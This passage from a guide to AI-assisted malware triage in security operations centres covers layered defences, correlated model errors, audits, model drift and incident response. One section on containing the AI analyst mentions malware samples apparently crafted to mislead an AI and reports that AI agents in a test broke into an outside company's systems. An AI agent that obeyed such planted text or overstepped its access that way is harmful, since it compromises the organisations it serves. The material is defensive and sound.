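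Good layered defences and a fast SOC closed off several routes at Organisation B and gave the defenders more chances to intervene, but the red team eventually took full control of the organisation's Windows network.

### A clear should close the case and nothing else

An AI's "harmless" verdict can unintentionally disable later layers of defence. To reduce false alarms, the triage software might add every cleared file to the list of permitted programs, set the EDR software to ignore it, or lower the severity of later alerts about it. If the AI was wrong about a file, the other layers then miss it too, and the AI's miss rate becomes the miss rate of the whole system, however many security products the company owns.

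The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related weakness in AI agents. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit the old "allow" decision later. A verdict on a file can go out of date in the same way. The invoice converter might contain nothing harmful when the AI reads it, but download something harmful a week later.

Clearing a program should therefore close the alert and change nothing else. The converter should run under the same EDR rules, network monitoring and account limits as any unfamiliar program. If it triggers another alert, the SOC should open a new case at full severity, and the analyst should not treat the earlier clearance as evidence that the program is harmless.

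Some exceptions are unavoidable, such as one for a backup program that copies large amounts of data every night. A person should approve each exception, limit it to one exact file and one kind of behaviour, and give it an expiry date.

This policy does produce more false alarms. In the queue of 10,000, adding a tool that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would raise false alarms from 396 to about 491, if its mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Organisation A shows how much harm false alarms can do, so a team should tune its rules before adding another layer.

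### When two layers miss the same malware

How much protection a second layer adds depends on which malware it misses. In the following illustration, the AI's miss rate is that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other figures are invented.

Suppose the AI misses 23% of malware and a second layer misses 20%. If their failures are independent, the second layer also misses 20% of what the AI missed, so 0.23 × 0.20 = 4.6% of all malware gets past both. But if the same files are hard for both, the second layer might miss 60% of what the AI missed. Then 0.23 × 0.60 = 13.8% gets past both, three times as much.

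For 1,000 pieces of malware, the second layer's misses would divide like this:

| | Among the 230 that the AI missed | Among the 770 that the AI caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 46 | 154 | 200 |
| Shared failures | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The total is the same in both rows, so the team can't tell which row applies from a vendor's recall figure for the second product. It needs to know what share of the malware missed by the AI that product would catch. Even with shared failures, the second layer is worth having because it reduces the misses from 23% to 13.8%, though this is a far smaller reduction than simple multiplication suggests.

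### Why failures are shared

Two products sold under different brand names can make the same mistakes because they use the same language model. Having a model review its own verdict is an extreme case of this, and it made the results worse in the alert tests by Tsegai and colleagues.

Different models can also fail on the same files because they receive the same extracted evidence. If a decompiler shows only a packer's wrapper, every model that reads its output misses the same code. In the test by Sava and colleagues, wrapped files were over-represented among the malware that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM 5.2 each cleared. A sandbox doesn't depend on the decompiler, so it may succeed on these files, although it can fail for other reasons.

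Products may also share a threat feed, a stream of information about known malware that many of them buy or exchange. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes an earlier study in which researchers scanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. They found five groups of antivirus engines whose detections were highly correlated, and concluded that copying other vendors' labels was widespread. Detections from ten engines are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent detections would be. If an AI analyst looks up the same detections before giving its verdict, its agreement with the engines adds little further evidence.

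Choosing models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or underlying design, and also when they are individually more accurate. A team that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two with similar weaknesses. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different developers made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

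A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outvoted.

None of these studies used malware, so their percentages don't apply to triage. They also don't show that all models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports scores for four pairs of models making the same mistakes on difficult science questions, ranging from 0.02 to 0.47. A team that wants to combine two models has to test that pair on malware.

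### A second model for the escalated files

Sava and colleagues tested pairs of models on malware, but only as a way to shorten the queue of escalated files. They used the verdicts from their main test to calculate what would have happened if a second model had judged the files that the first one escalated.

Of the 56 possible pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest. The second model cut the queue from 44 files to 35 and raised the share of malware in it from 84% to 94%. The published figures imply that it correctly cleared five harmless files and correctly flagged two pieces of malware, but also cleared two pieces of malware that the first model had escalated. Total misses rose from 68 to 70. Balanced accuracy on the triage reading rose from 0.855 to 0.860, a gain smaller than the random variation between runs.

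Gemma 4 26B might be a better second model for a team that worries about missing malware. It halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's queue to 22 files, flagging 18 pieces of malware and four harmless files and clearing no malware. Balanced accuracy stayed at 0.855. Both results come from comparing many pairs of models after the test, so they may not hold for other files.

Even a perfect second model in this position would have missed the 68 pieces of malware that Gemini 3.1 Pro had cleared, because they were never in the queue. It could have improved the result only by clearing the seven harmless files that Gemini had escalated, which would have raised balanced accuracy to about 0.867.

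A layer can recover missed malware only if it covers the files that the AI cleared. In the queue of 10,000, that means about 9,300 files, and running a second large model on all of them could be expensive. EDR and network monitoring already cover every program that runs on a monitored machine, including any the AI cleared, at no extra cost per file. This is a strong reason to fund them before a second model.

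### How to contain the AI analyst

The AI analyst also needs containment, because it handles malware, reads text that attackers wrote and can run tools. If a sample misleads it, as Gaslight was apparently meant to do, the damage depends on the AI's permissions. In 2026, OpenAI models running as agents in a test broke into the real systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

The agent and its tools should run in a disposable lab, which can be a virtual machine or container (an isolated environment inside a real computer). Zeltser treats this isolation as the primary security boundary. The REMnux software that connects an agent to its tools has some protection against prompt injection, but he doesn't rely on it alone. The team should save a clean copy of the lab and restore it after each case, which also keeps the agent from finding an earlier report and repeating its conclusions.

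**Restricted connections.** NVIDIA's AI red team considers it mandatory to control an AI agent's outbound connections. If the agent can't contact arbitrary sites, an attacker who has misled it must find another weakness before using it to send data out or open a remote connection.

The right restriction depends on where the agent runs. The REMnux documentation describes two arrangements. If the agent runs inside the lab, the lab needs a connection to the AI provider, and a firewall can block everything else. If the agent runs on the analyst's own computer, the lab needs no internet access, but text from the malware reaches an agent on a machine that may also hold email and passwords. The documentation rates the chance of a successful prompt injection as small. Running the agent in the lab still seems safer, since a misled agent can do less damage there. A model that runs on the team's own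 hardware removes the need for an outside connection.

When a team uses an outside AI provider, the sample stays in the lab, but Zeltser points out that extracted text and summaries go to the provider. These may include a victim's data. The team should therefore check how the provider handles data and avoid free services that might train on it.

**Minimal credentials.** An agent that reads files needs no administrator rights, and one that searches a SIEM needs only read permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend temporary credentials that expire when the job is done. Anthropic's documentation also describes having a separate program add the password or key to the agent's requests, so the agent can use a service without holding the credential.

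The agencies also advise separating agents by function. For example, a SOC could have one agent read suspicious files and another, which never reads them, isolate machines. The first agent should pass on its verdict in a fixed format, because free text could carry an attacker's message to the agent that isolates machines.

**Approval for risky steps.** In addition to the approval rules for responses such as isolating a server, the agent should ask for approval before it uploads a file, installs a tool or runs the sample. Subscribers to VirusTotal can retrieve files that others have submitted, so an agent that uploads a suspicious invoice could disclose a customer's details. The upload might also reveal to the attacker that someone has found the malware. NVIDIA warns that people who receive many requests may get used to approving them without reading them, so the software should forbid any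 step that the agent never needs.

The agencies recommend isolating agents where they can't write to logs. A separate program should record each tool the agent runs and the result, and store the record outside the lab so that it survives when the team deletes the machine. Reviewers can then compare the agent's report with what happened. A limit on running time also helps, because it prevents an agent from repeating a failed step for hours.

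These measures limit what a misled agent can do to the company's systems, but a perfectly isolated agent can still clear malware.

### A large SOC and a small firm

A large company can run most of these layers itself, but a small firm will usually buy a managed service, where an outside provider watches the firm's alerts and may use AI to triage them. The table shows a reasonable division of the work.

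| Task | Large company with its own SOC | Small firm with a managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to EDR alerts | Its own analysts, with one team able to see every alert about a machine | The provider, with written authority to isolate laptops at any hour |
| Running suspicious files | Its own sandbox and contained AI lab | The provider; the firm should not handle malware itself |
| Network monitoring | Sensors inside the network and at its edge | Basic blocking and logging, with alerts going to the provider |
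| Permitted programs | Different lists for different departments | One short list, which is easier to maintain because there are fewer programs |
| Privileges and backups | Specialist teams | The firm itself, perhaps with help from an IT contractor |

The large company has more layers, but it may struggle to make them work together, as Organisation A did. It needs a current record of who owns each system, and its analysts need the authority to act without waiting for another department. It has enough staff to test whether two products miss the same malware.

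A small firm can't easily run such tests, so it should put more effort into defences that don't depend on judging whether a file is malicious. Withholding administrator rights from employees, allowing only a short list of programs and keeping a protected backup all help even when nobody is monitoring the system. CISA argues that manufacturers should do more of this work by making products secure by default. Until they do, a small firm can at least favour products that come with safe settings.

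When a managed service provider finds an attack on one customer, it can search for the same attack at all the others, which a small firm could never do alone. But the provider knows less about each customer, and its mistakes can spread just as widely. If it uses one supplier for its AI analyst, EDR software and threat feed, a single blind spot could affect every layer at every customer.

Before signing the contract, the firm should ask which alerts the AI may close without human review, and whether the EDR software changes what it blocks or reports when the AI clears a file. It should also ask which layers of defence come from different suppliers and whether it can obtain its own logs. The provider will probably need administrator access to the firm's computers, but it should not have access to the protected backup. Otherwise, an attacker who broke into the provider could use the same account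 to encrypt the firm's data and delete the backup.

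## How should a team test the AI, monitor it, and respond when it has cleared malware?

A team should test the AI on its own files before letting it clear anything, keep checking a random sample of what it clears, and decide in advance who will do the work if it fails. One good test result isn't enough, because results go out of date. In a study at Baidu, an AI system that had caught every threat in one set of alerts missed about a fifth of the threats in a later set.

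### A trial before the AI decides anything

A sensible trial has five steps:

1. The team measures its present process, including how long each file takes, how many harmless files it flags and how much malware it clears when someone tests it with known samples. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether an AI that clears 23% of malware would be an improvement.
2. The team writes down the limits that the AI must meet, before anyone has seen its results.
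3. The AI judges recent files from the live queue for several weeks, but its verdicts have no effect. The existing process still makes every decision.
4. The AI also judges a trusted test set of malware and harmless files whose nature the team already knows. This set should include many packed files, very large files, and files containing text meant to mislead an AI.
5. About a month later, the team looks up the live files again, because antivirus engines will by then recognise some malware that they didn't know at first. It then compares all the results with the limits.

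The team needs both the live files and the test set. If 1% of the live files are malware, 10,000 of them include about 9,900 harmless files, enough to measure a 4% false-alarm rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. But they include only about 100 pieces of malware, and the team won't be able to identify all of them. The test set measures how much malware the AI clears, but it is a poor guide to the workload on a normal day.

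The team should examine the files on which the AI and the existing process disagree. It should also examine a random sample of the files that both cleared, because both may have missed the same malware.

Many published tests are too small or too narrow to replace a local trial. Jajodia and colleagues tested alert triage on one set of 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, and another of 35 alerts, five of them real attacks. A system that caught all five could still have a true miss rate as high as 45%. Sava and colleagues used 300 pieces of malware but included no disputed files or .NET programs, both of which a company's own queue will contain.

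The limits should cover both missed malware and workload. Suppose the team wants to be 95% confident that the AI clears less than 10% of malware. On a test set with 300 pieces of malware, the AI may then clear no more than about 20. Suppose the team can also handle at most 1,000 flagged or escalated files out of every 10,000. At the rates Sava and colleagues measured, Gemini 3.1 Pro would meet the workload limit but clear 68 of the 300. DeepSeek V4 Pro would clear only 10 but send people about 6,700 of every 10,000 files.

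A team in this position would do better to narrow what the AI may clear than to relax one of the limits. It could let the AI clear only a narrower class, such as small programs with no wrapper, and test that class separately with fresh samples. If no class passes, the AI can still assist analysts without closing any cases.

### What to ask a vendor for

Even careful research on language models in security often has weaknesses that a buyer should ask about. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. The review doesn't cover vendors' own tests, which usually get less outside scrutiny.

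Several of the pitfalls translate directly into questions for a vendor:

| Evidence to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The number of malicious and harmless files that the AI flagged, escalated and cleared | A single accuracy figure can hide a high miss rate |
| The exact model version and settings in the test, and those in the product | One product name can cover several versions with different error rates |
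| The dates of the test files and of the model's training data | The model may have seen the answers in training |
| How much of each file or log reached the model | Software may cut off long inputs without telling the user |
| Who decided which files were malware | Another language model may have supplied the labels, with its own mistakes |
| Whether the vendor adjusted its instructions on the same files it reported | Small changes in wording can change a model's answers |

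Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of some of these problems. When they let 20% of the test data leak into a model's training data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. They also found that precision and recall changed significantly with a model's version and with quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. A vendor that tested the full model but sells a compressed one should therefore repeat the test on the compressed model.

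The buyer also needs access to the product's records. Zhao and colleagues point out that analysts have no reasoning to check when a system returns only a label. The records should include the model's input as well as its explanation, because a persuasive explanation may leave out evidence the model never saw.

The contract should require the vendor to announce model changes in advance and to report incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the American government's guide to incident response, supports the reporting requirement. It recommends that requirements for suppliers cover security performance, incident disclosure and the sharing of threat information. Customers need to know when the vendor's AI has missed an attack elsewhere so that they can check for the same miss on their own systems.

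### How many cleared files to audit

Once the AI is clearing files, the team can use blind reviews of randomly chosen cleared files to estimate how much malware is among them.

Let q be the share of cleared files that are malware. The chance that n randomly chosen files contain no malware is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

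(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 cleared files finds no malware, the team can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of cleared files are malware. This is weak evidence when only 1% of incoming files are malware, because an AI that cleared everything would do about as well. In the example queue of 10,000 files, about 0.24% of the files Gemini 3.1 Pro clears are malware, which means it misses nearly a quarter of the malware. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.24%, the team would have to audit about 1,230 cleared files and find no malware.

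At 20 files a day, that takes about 12 weeks. An AI's true rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.12%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 1,230 files without a miss. Finding one piece of malware raises the upper bound to about 0.39%, so the team should report the new bound and not just whether the AI passed.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise all the malware they look at. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles, and the team needs about 2,460 files to reach the same conclusion. A quick second look by an analyst who relies on the same decompiler output could therefore make the result look much better than it is. The team should check at least part of the sample with a sandbox and a log search.

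### Planted cases and later rechecks

Random audits take too long to reveal a sudden problem, so the team should also plant cases with known answers in the queue. For alerts, it can replay a recorded attack through a copy of its SIEM, as Tsegai and colleagues did in their benchmark. For files, it can send known malware through the isolated lab where the AI examines files. The samples should never reach an employee's computer, and incident responders need a way to recognise them.

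Testing with planted samples takes far fewer files because every one is malware. Suppose the team plants 50 samples a week and the AI normally flags or escalates 40. If the AI had not changed, the chance of it flagging or escalating 30 or fewer in a given week would be about one in a thousand. The team should keep replacing old samples, since the AI may recognise a well-known file by its reputation without analysing the code. Even new samples may be easier to detect than malware from a determined attacker.

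Later rechecks are automatic, so they can cover every cleared file. The system stores each file's hash and looks it up again after, say, a week, a month and three months. Nelson and colleagues similarly suggest using new threat information to identify activity that might otherwise seem harmless. For the backdoor variant that Project Ire identified, a recheck after one week would have found several more detections. But a recheck finds only malware that somebody else has already discovered, so it is least useful against malware written for a single company.

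### Why old results stop being valid

Teams need to keep testing the AI because malware changes. A test set from last year can't show how the AI handles a packer that appeared last month. The AI's error rate can also change when the malware stays the same.

An organisation that uses a model over the internet depends on the provider to keep running the same one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a provider may alter a model already in service, including further training, quantization and new system instructions. Customers who have chosen a fixed version expect it to stay the same but have no practical way to verify that it has.

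*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap test for such changes. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. The test repeatedly sends a service a very short message, records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, and checks whether their averages have shifted by more than the usual random variation. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method that repeatedly asks the model exam questions.

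The researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, affecting 29 services. Some of these may have been hardware or software changes that made no difference to users. The method also requires the provider to reveal the probabilities, and only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. A SOC that can't use this method can use its planted cases instead, which are less sensitive but measure the errors the SOC cares about. Running an open-weight model on the company's own computers prevents silent updates.

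### REFINE and the changing standards of a SOC

An AI can also become outdated when the organisation changes. For example, analysts might escalate alerts about a known malicious server, then start dismissing them once the firewall blocks that server. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system designed to keep up with such changes and tests it on alerts from a large company's SOC.

REFINE stores the SOC's triage rules in a written document that a language model consults for every alert. It creates and revises the document in four steps:

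1. The model reads 100 past alerts along with the analysts' decisions, and writes a first version of the rules.
2. It applies the rules to small batches of alerts and revises them after mistakes, giving priority to missed threats over false alarms.
3. From all the versions, the system picks the most accurate one that caught every threat among the 100 alerts. If no version did, people continue to triage those alerts.
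4. Once the rules are in use, people check samples of the alerts that the AI closed. A single missed threat, or a significant fall in accuracy, starts the process again with recent alerts.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on four types of alert. For each type, they tuned the rules on 100 earlier alerts and then tested them on 150 strictly later ones. The figures are averages of three runs with the model DeepSeek-V3.2:

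| Type of alert | Threats among the later alerts | Recall, earlier → later | Accuracy, earlier → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.780 → 0.630 |
| Suspicious programs on computers | 60 | 1.000 → 0.807 | 0.763 → 0.777 |
| Theft of login credentials | 19 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.907 → 0.537 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.990 → 0.983 |

The result for suspicious programs is the most worrying and the closest to malware triage. The rules had caught all 40 threats among the earlier alerts but missed about 12 of the 60 among the later ones. Overall accuracy still rose slightly because the system handled harmless alerts better. A SOC that monitored only accuracy would have missed the drop in detection, so it also needs to check the alerts that the AI closes.

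For credential theft, the rules still caught every threat, but they escalated about 69 of 131 harmless alerts (53%), up from roughly 10% in the earlier period. Most of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared before, such as new security software and applications that new employees used. The rules dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. This fall in accuracy therefore reflects a change in the company's software more than in what its analysts considered dangerous.

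REFINE caught 81% of the later threats from suspicious programs, while two other methods of tuning the rules caught only 49% and 58%. The same model without any tuned rules caught 77%. Tuning an AI on past decisions can therefore make it miss more new threats, even when its results on the old alerts look excellent.

The study has important limits. The AI was scored against the analysts' everyday decisions, so if they had wrongly dismissed an attack, the AI would have got credit for dismissing it too. The researchers deliberately included more threats than a normal queue would contain, and didn't consider attackers who try to exploit the rules. One test had only five threats and another had 19, so perfect recall is weak evidence. The results come from a single round of tuning, so they don't show whether repeating the process would have restored the lost recall.

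### When to retest or take the work back

The team should agree on the triggers before the AI goes into service, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep it running. These are reasonable ones:

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Anyone confirms that the AI cleared malware | Stops it from clearing similar files, then investigates |
| The AI catches significantly fewer planted cases | Stops all clearing until it knows why |
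| The provider changes the model, or a check suggests that it has | Stops all clearing until the AI passes the full test set again |
| The team changes the instructions, the decompiler or another tool | Tests the new version without effect on real cases first |
| The share of flagged, escalated or cleared files shifts sharply | Examines a sample from before and after the change |
| The company introduces widely used new software | Tests alerts from that software separately |
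| Three months pass without a full test | Repeats it with recent files |

For the fifth trigger, the team can adapt a threshold that Chen and colleagues suggest for accuracy: a drop to more than two standard deviations below the recent average. Repeated runs of the same model can disagree on individual files, so one changed verdict isn't a reason to stop.

If the example queue arrived every day, analysts would struggle to take back all the AI's work. Checking the files it now clears by hand would occupy 194 analysts full-time, even at ten minutes per file. A SOC with five analysts therefore needs a fallback that doesn't require people to read everything. It could run the files in a sandbox, use an older scanner to rank the rest, and give analysts only the highest-ranked files and those from important systems. In the meantime, a list of permitted programs can keep unexamined ones from starting.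 This will delay some employees' work, so managers should agree to the delays in advance.

### One missed file, from discovery to repair

NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, is a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It replaced a version from 2012, when most incidents were fairly small and took only a day or two to resolve. The new guide describes recoveries that take weeks or months, and advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they learn them. Zhao and colleagues cite it as requiring AI triage systems to remain auditable, but it mentions AI only as one kind of risk that an organisation faces. Its advice still applies when the AI misses a malicious file, although a SOC has to add its own steps for the AI.

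In an invented case, the AI clears the invoice converter on a Monday. Eleven days later, an automatic recheck finds that nine antivirus engines now detect it as a backdoor.

**Containing the attack.** An analyst searches the EDR records and finds the converter on three laptops in the accounts department, one of which has been contacting an unknown server every night. The team isolates all three within 20 minutes, blocks the server and resets the employees' passwords, which the attacker may have stolen. The team could have left one laptop connected to learn more about the attacker, but Nelson and colleagues warn that such a delay can let an attacker reach other systems.

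Before anyone repairs the AI or runs it on the file again, the team copies the original case to storage that the AI's account can't change. The copy includes the file, everything the tools extracted from it, the AI's instructions, the versions of the model and tools, each step the AI took and its final report. Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting the integrity of both the incident data and the record of the investigation. They treat the data as evidence even though most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution. Saving the AI's inputs is especially important because the provider may have changed the model in the past 11 days, in which case nobody could reproduce the original verdict.

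**Looking for the same attack elsewhere.** The team searches every computer for the converter, the server's address and the setting that restarts the backdoor after a reboot. According to Nelson and colleagues, a superficial search can allow an incident to continue unnoticed on other machines. The team finds the same backdoor, with a different name and hash, on a fourth laptop in the sales department.

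The saved record shows that the decompiler had recovered only 14 functions from a large file. The converter was inside a new kind of installer that the identification tool didn't recognise, so the rule for escalating wrapped files never applied. The same conditions could have hidden any type of malware, so the team searches for other files that met them. It finds 1,840 large files that the AI had cleared in the past 60 days even though the decompiler recovered very few functions from them.

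The team reopens all 1,840 cases and stops the AI from clearing any more files like them. Ten sandboxes, at five minutes per file, finish in about 15 hours and settle 1,600 cases. Analysts review the other 240 at ten minutes each, which takes 40 hours. They find one more malicious program, which shows unwanted ads.

Forty hours is the whole team's capacity for a day, and its five analysts are already busy with the normal queue and the four infected laptops. The company therefore calls in an outside firm already under contract. Nelson and colleagues list such help as a normal way to staff a response, and they advise spelling out in the contract what the firm may do. About 31 new files of this kind still arrive each day, but only about four need an analyst after the sandbox has run, and the team can handle those for as long as the repair takes.

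If the record had shown that the model read the malicious code and still judged it harmless, the team would have had no such simple condition to search for. The team could have run the saved input several times to see whether the model made the same mistake each time. Until the team understood the cause, it would have had to stop the AI from clearing a much broader class of programs, such as all unfamiliar ones from the internet.

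**Restoring the laptops.** The backdoor was on the laptops for up to 11 days, so recent backups may contain it too. The team erases the machines, reinstalls Windows, checks the backup for signs of the attack and then restores only the employees' documents. Nelson and colleagues also recommend checking restored systems and fixing the causes of an incident before anyone uses the systems again. The employees confirm that their programs work, and the team watches the four laptops closely for the next few weeks. The company's lawyers decide whether it has to notify customers whose invoices were on the machines.

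**Repairing and retesting the AI.** The team adds a rule that sends any large file with very few recovered functions to the sandbox, whatever the AI's verdict. It also adds the converter to the test set, but passing that test proves little because the team wrote the rule with that file in mind. The new version must therefore also meet the original limits on other wrapped files. It then runs for two weeks without affecting real cases. After that, the AI may clear such files again, but at first an analyst checks a larger sample of them than usual.

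Finally, the team writes a report on the attack, how the team responded and the lessons learned. The report should also record how the company discovered the AI's mistake. Here an automatic recheck found it, but only after other organisations had detected the backdoor. The nightly connections to an unknown server had gone unnoticed for more than a week, so the team would have good reason to improve its network monitoring as well as the AI.
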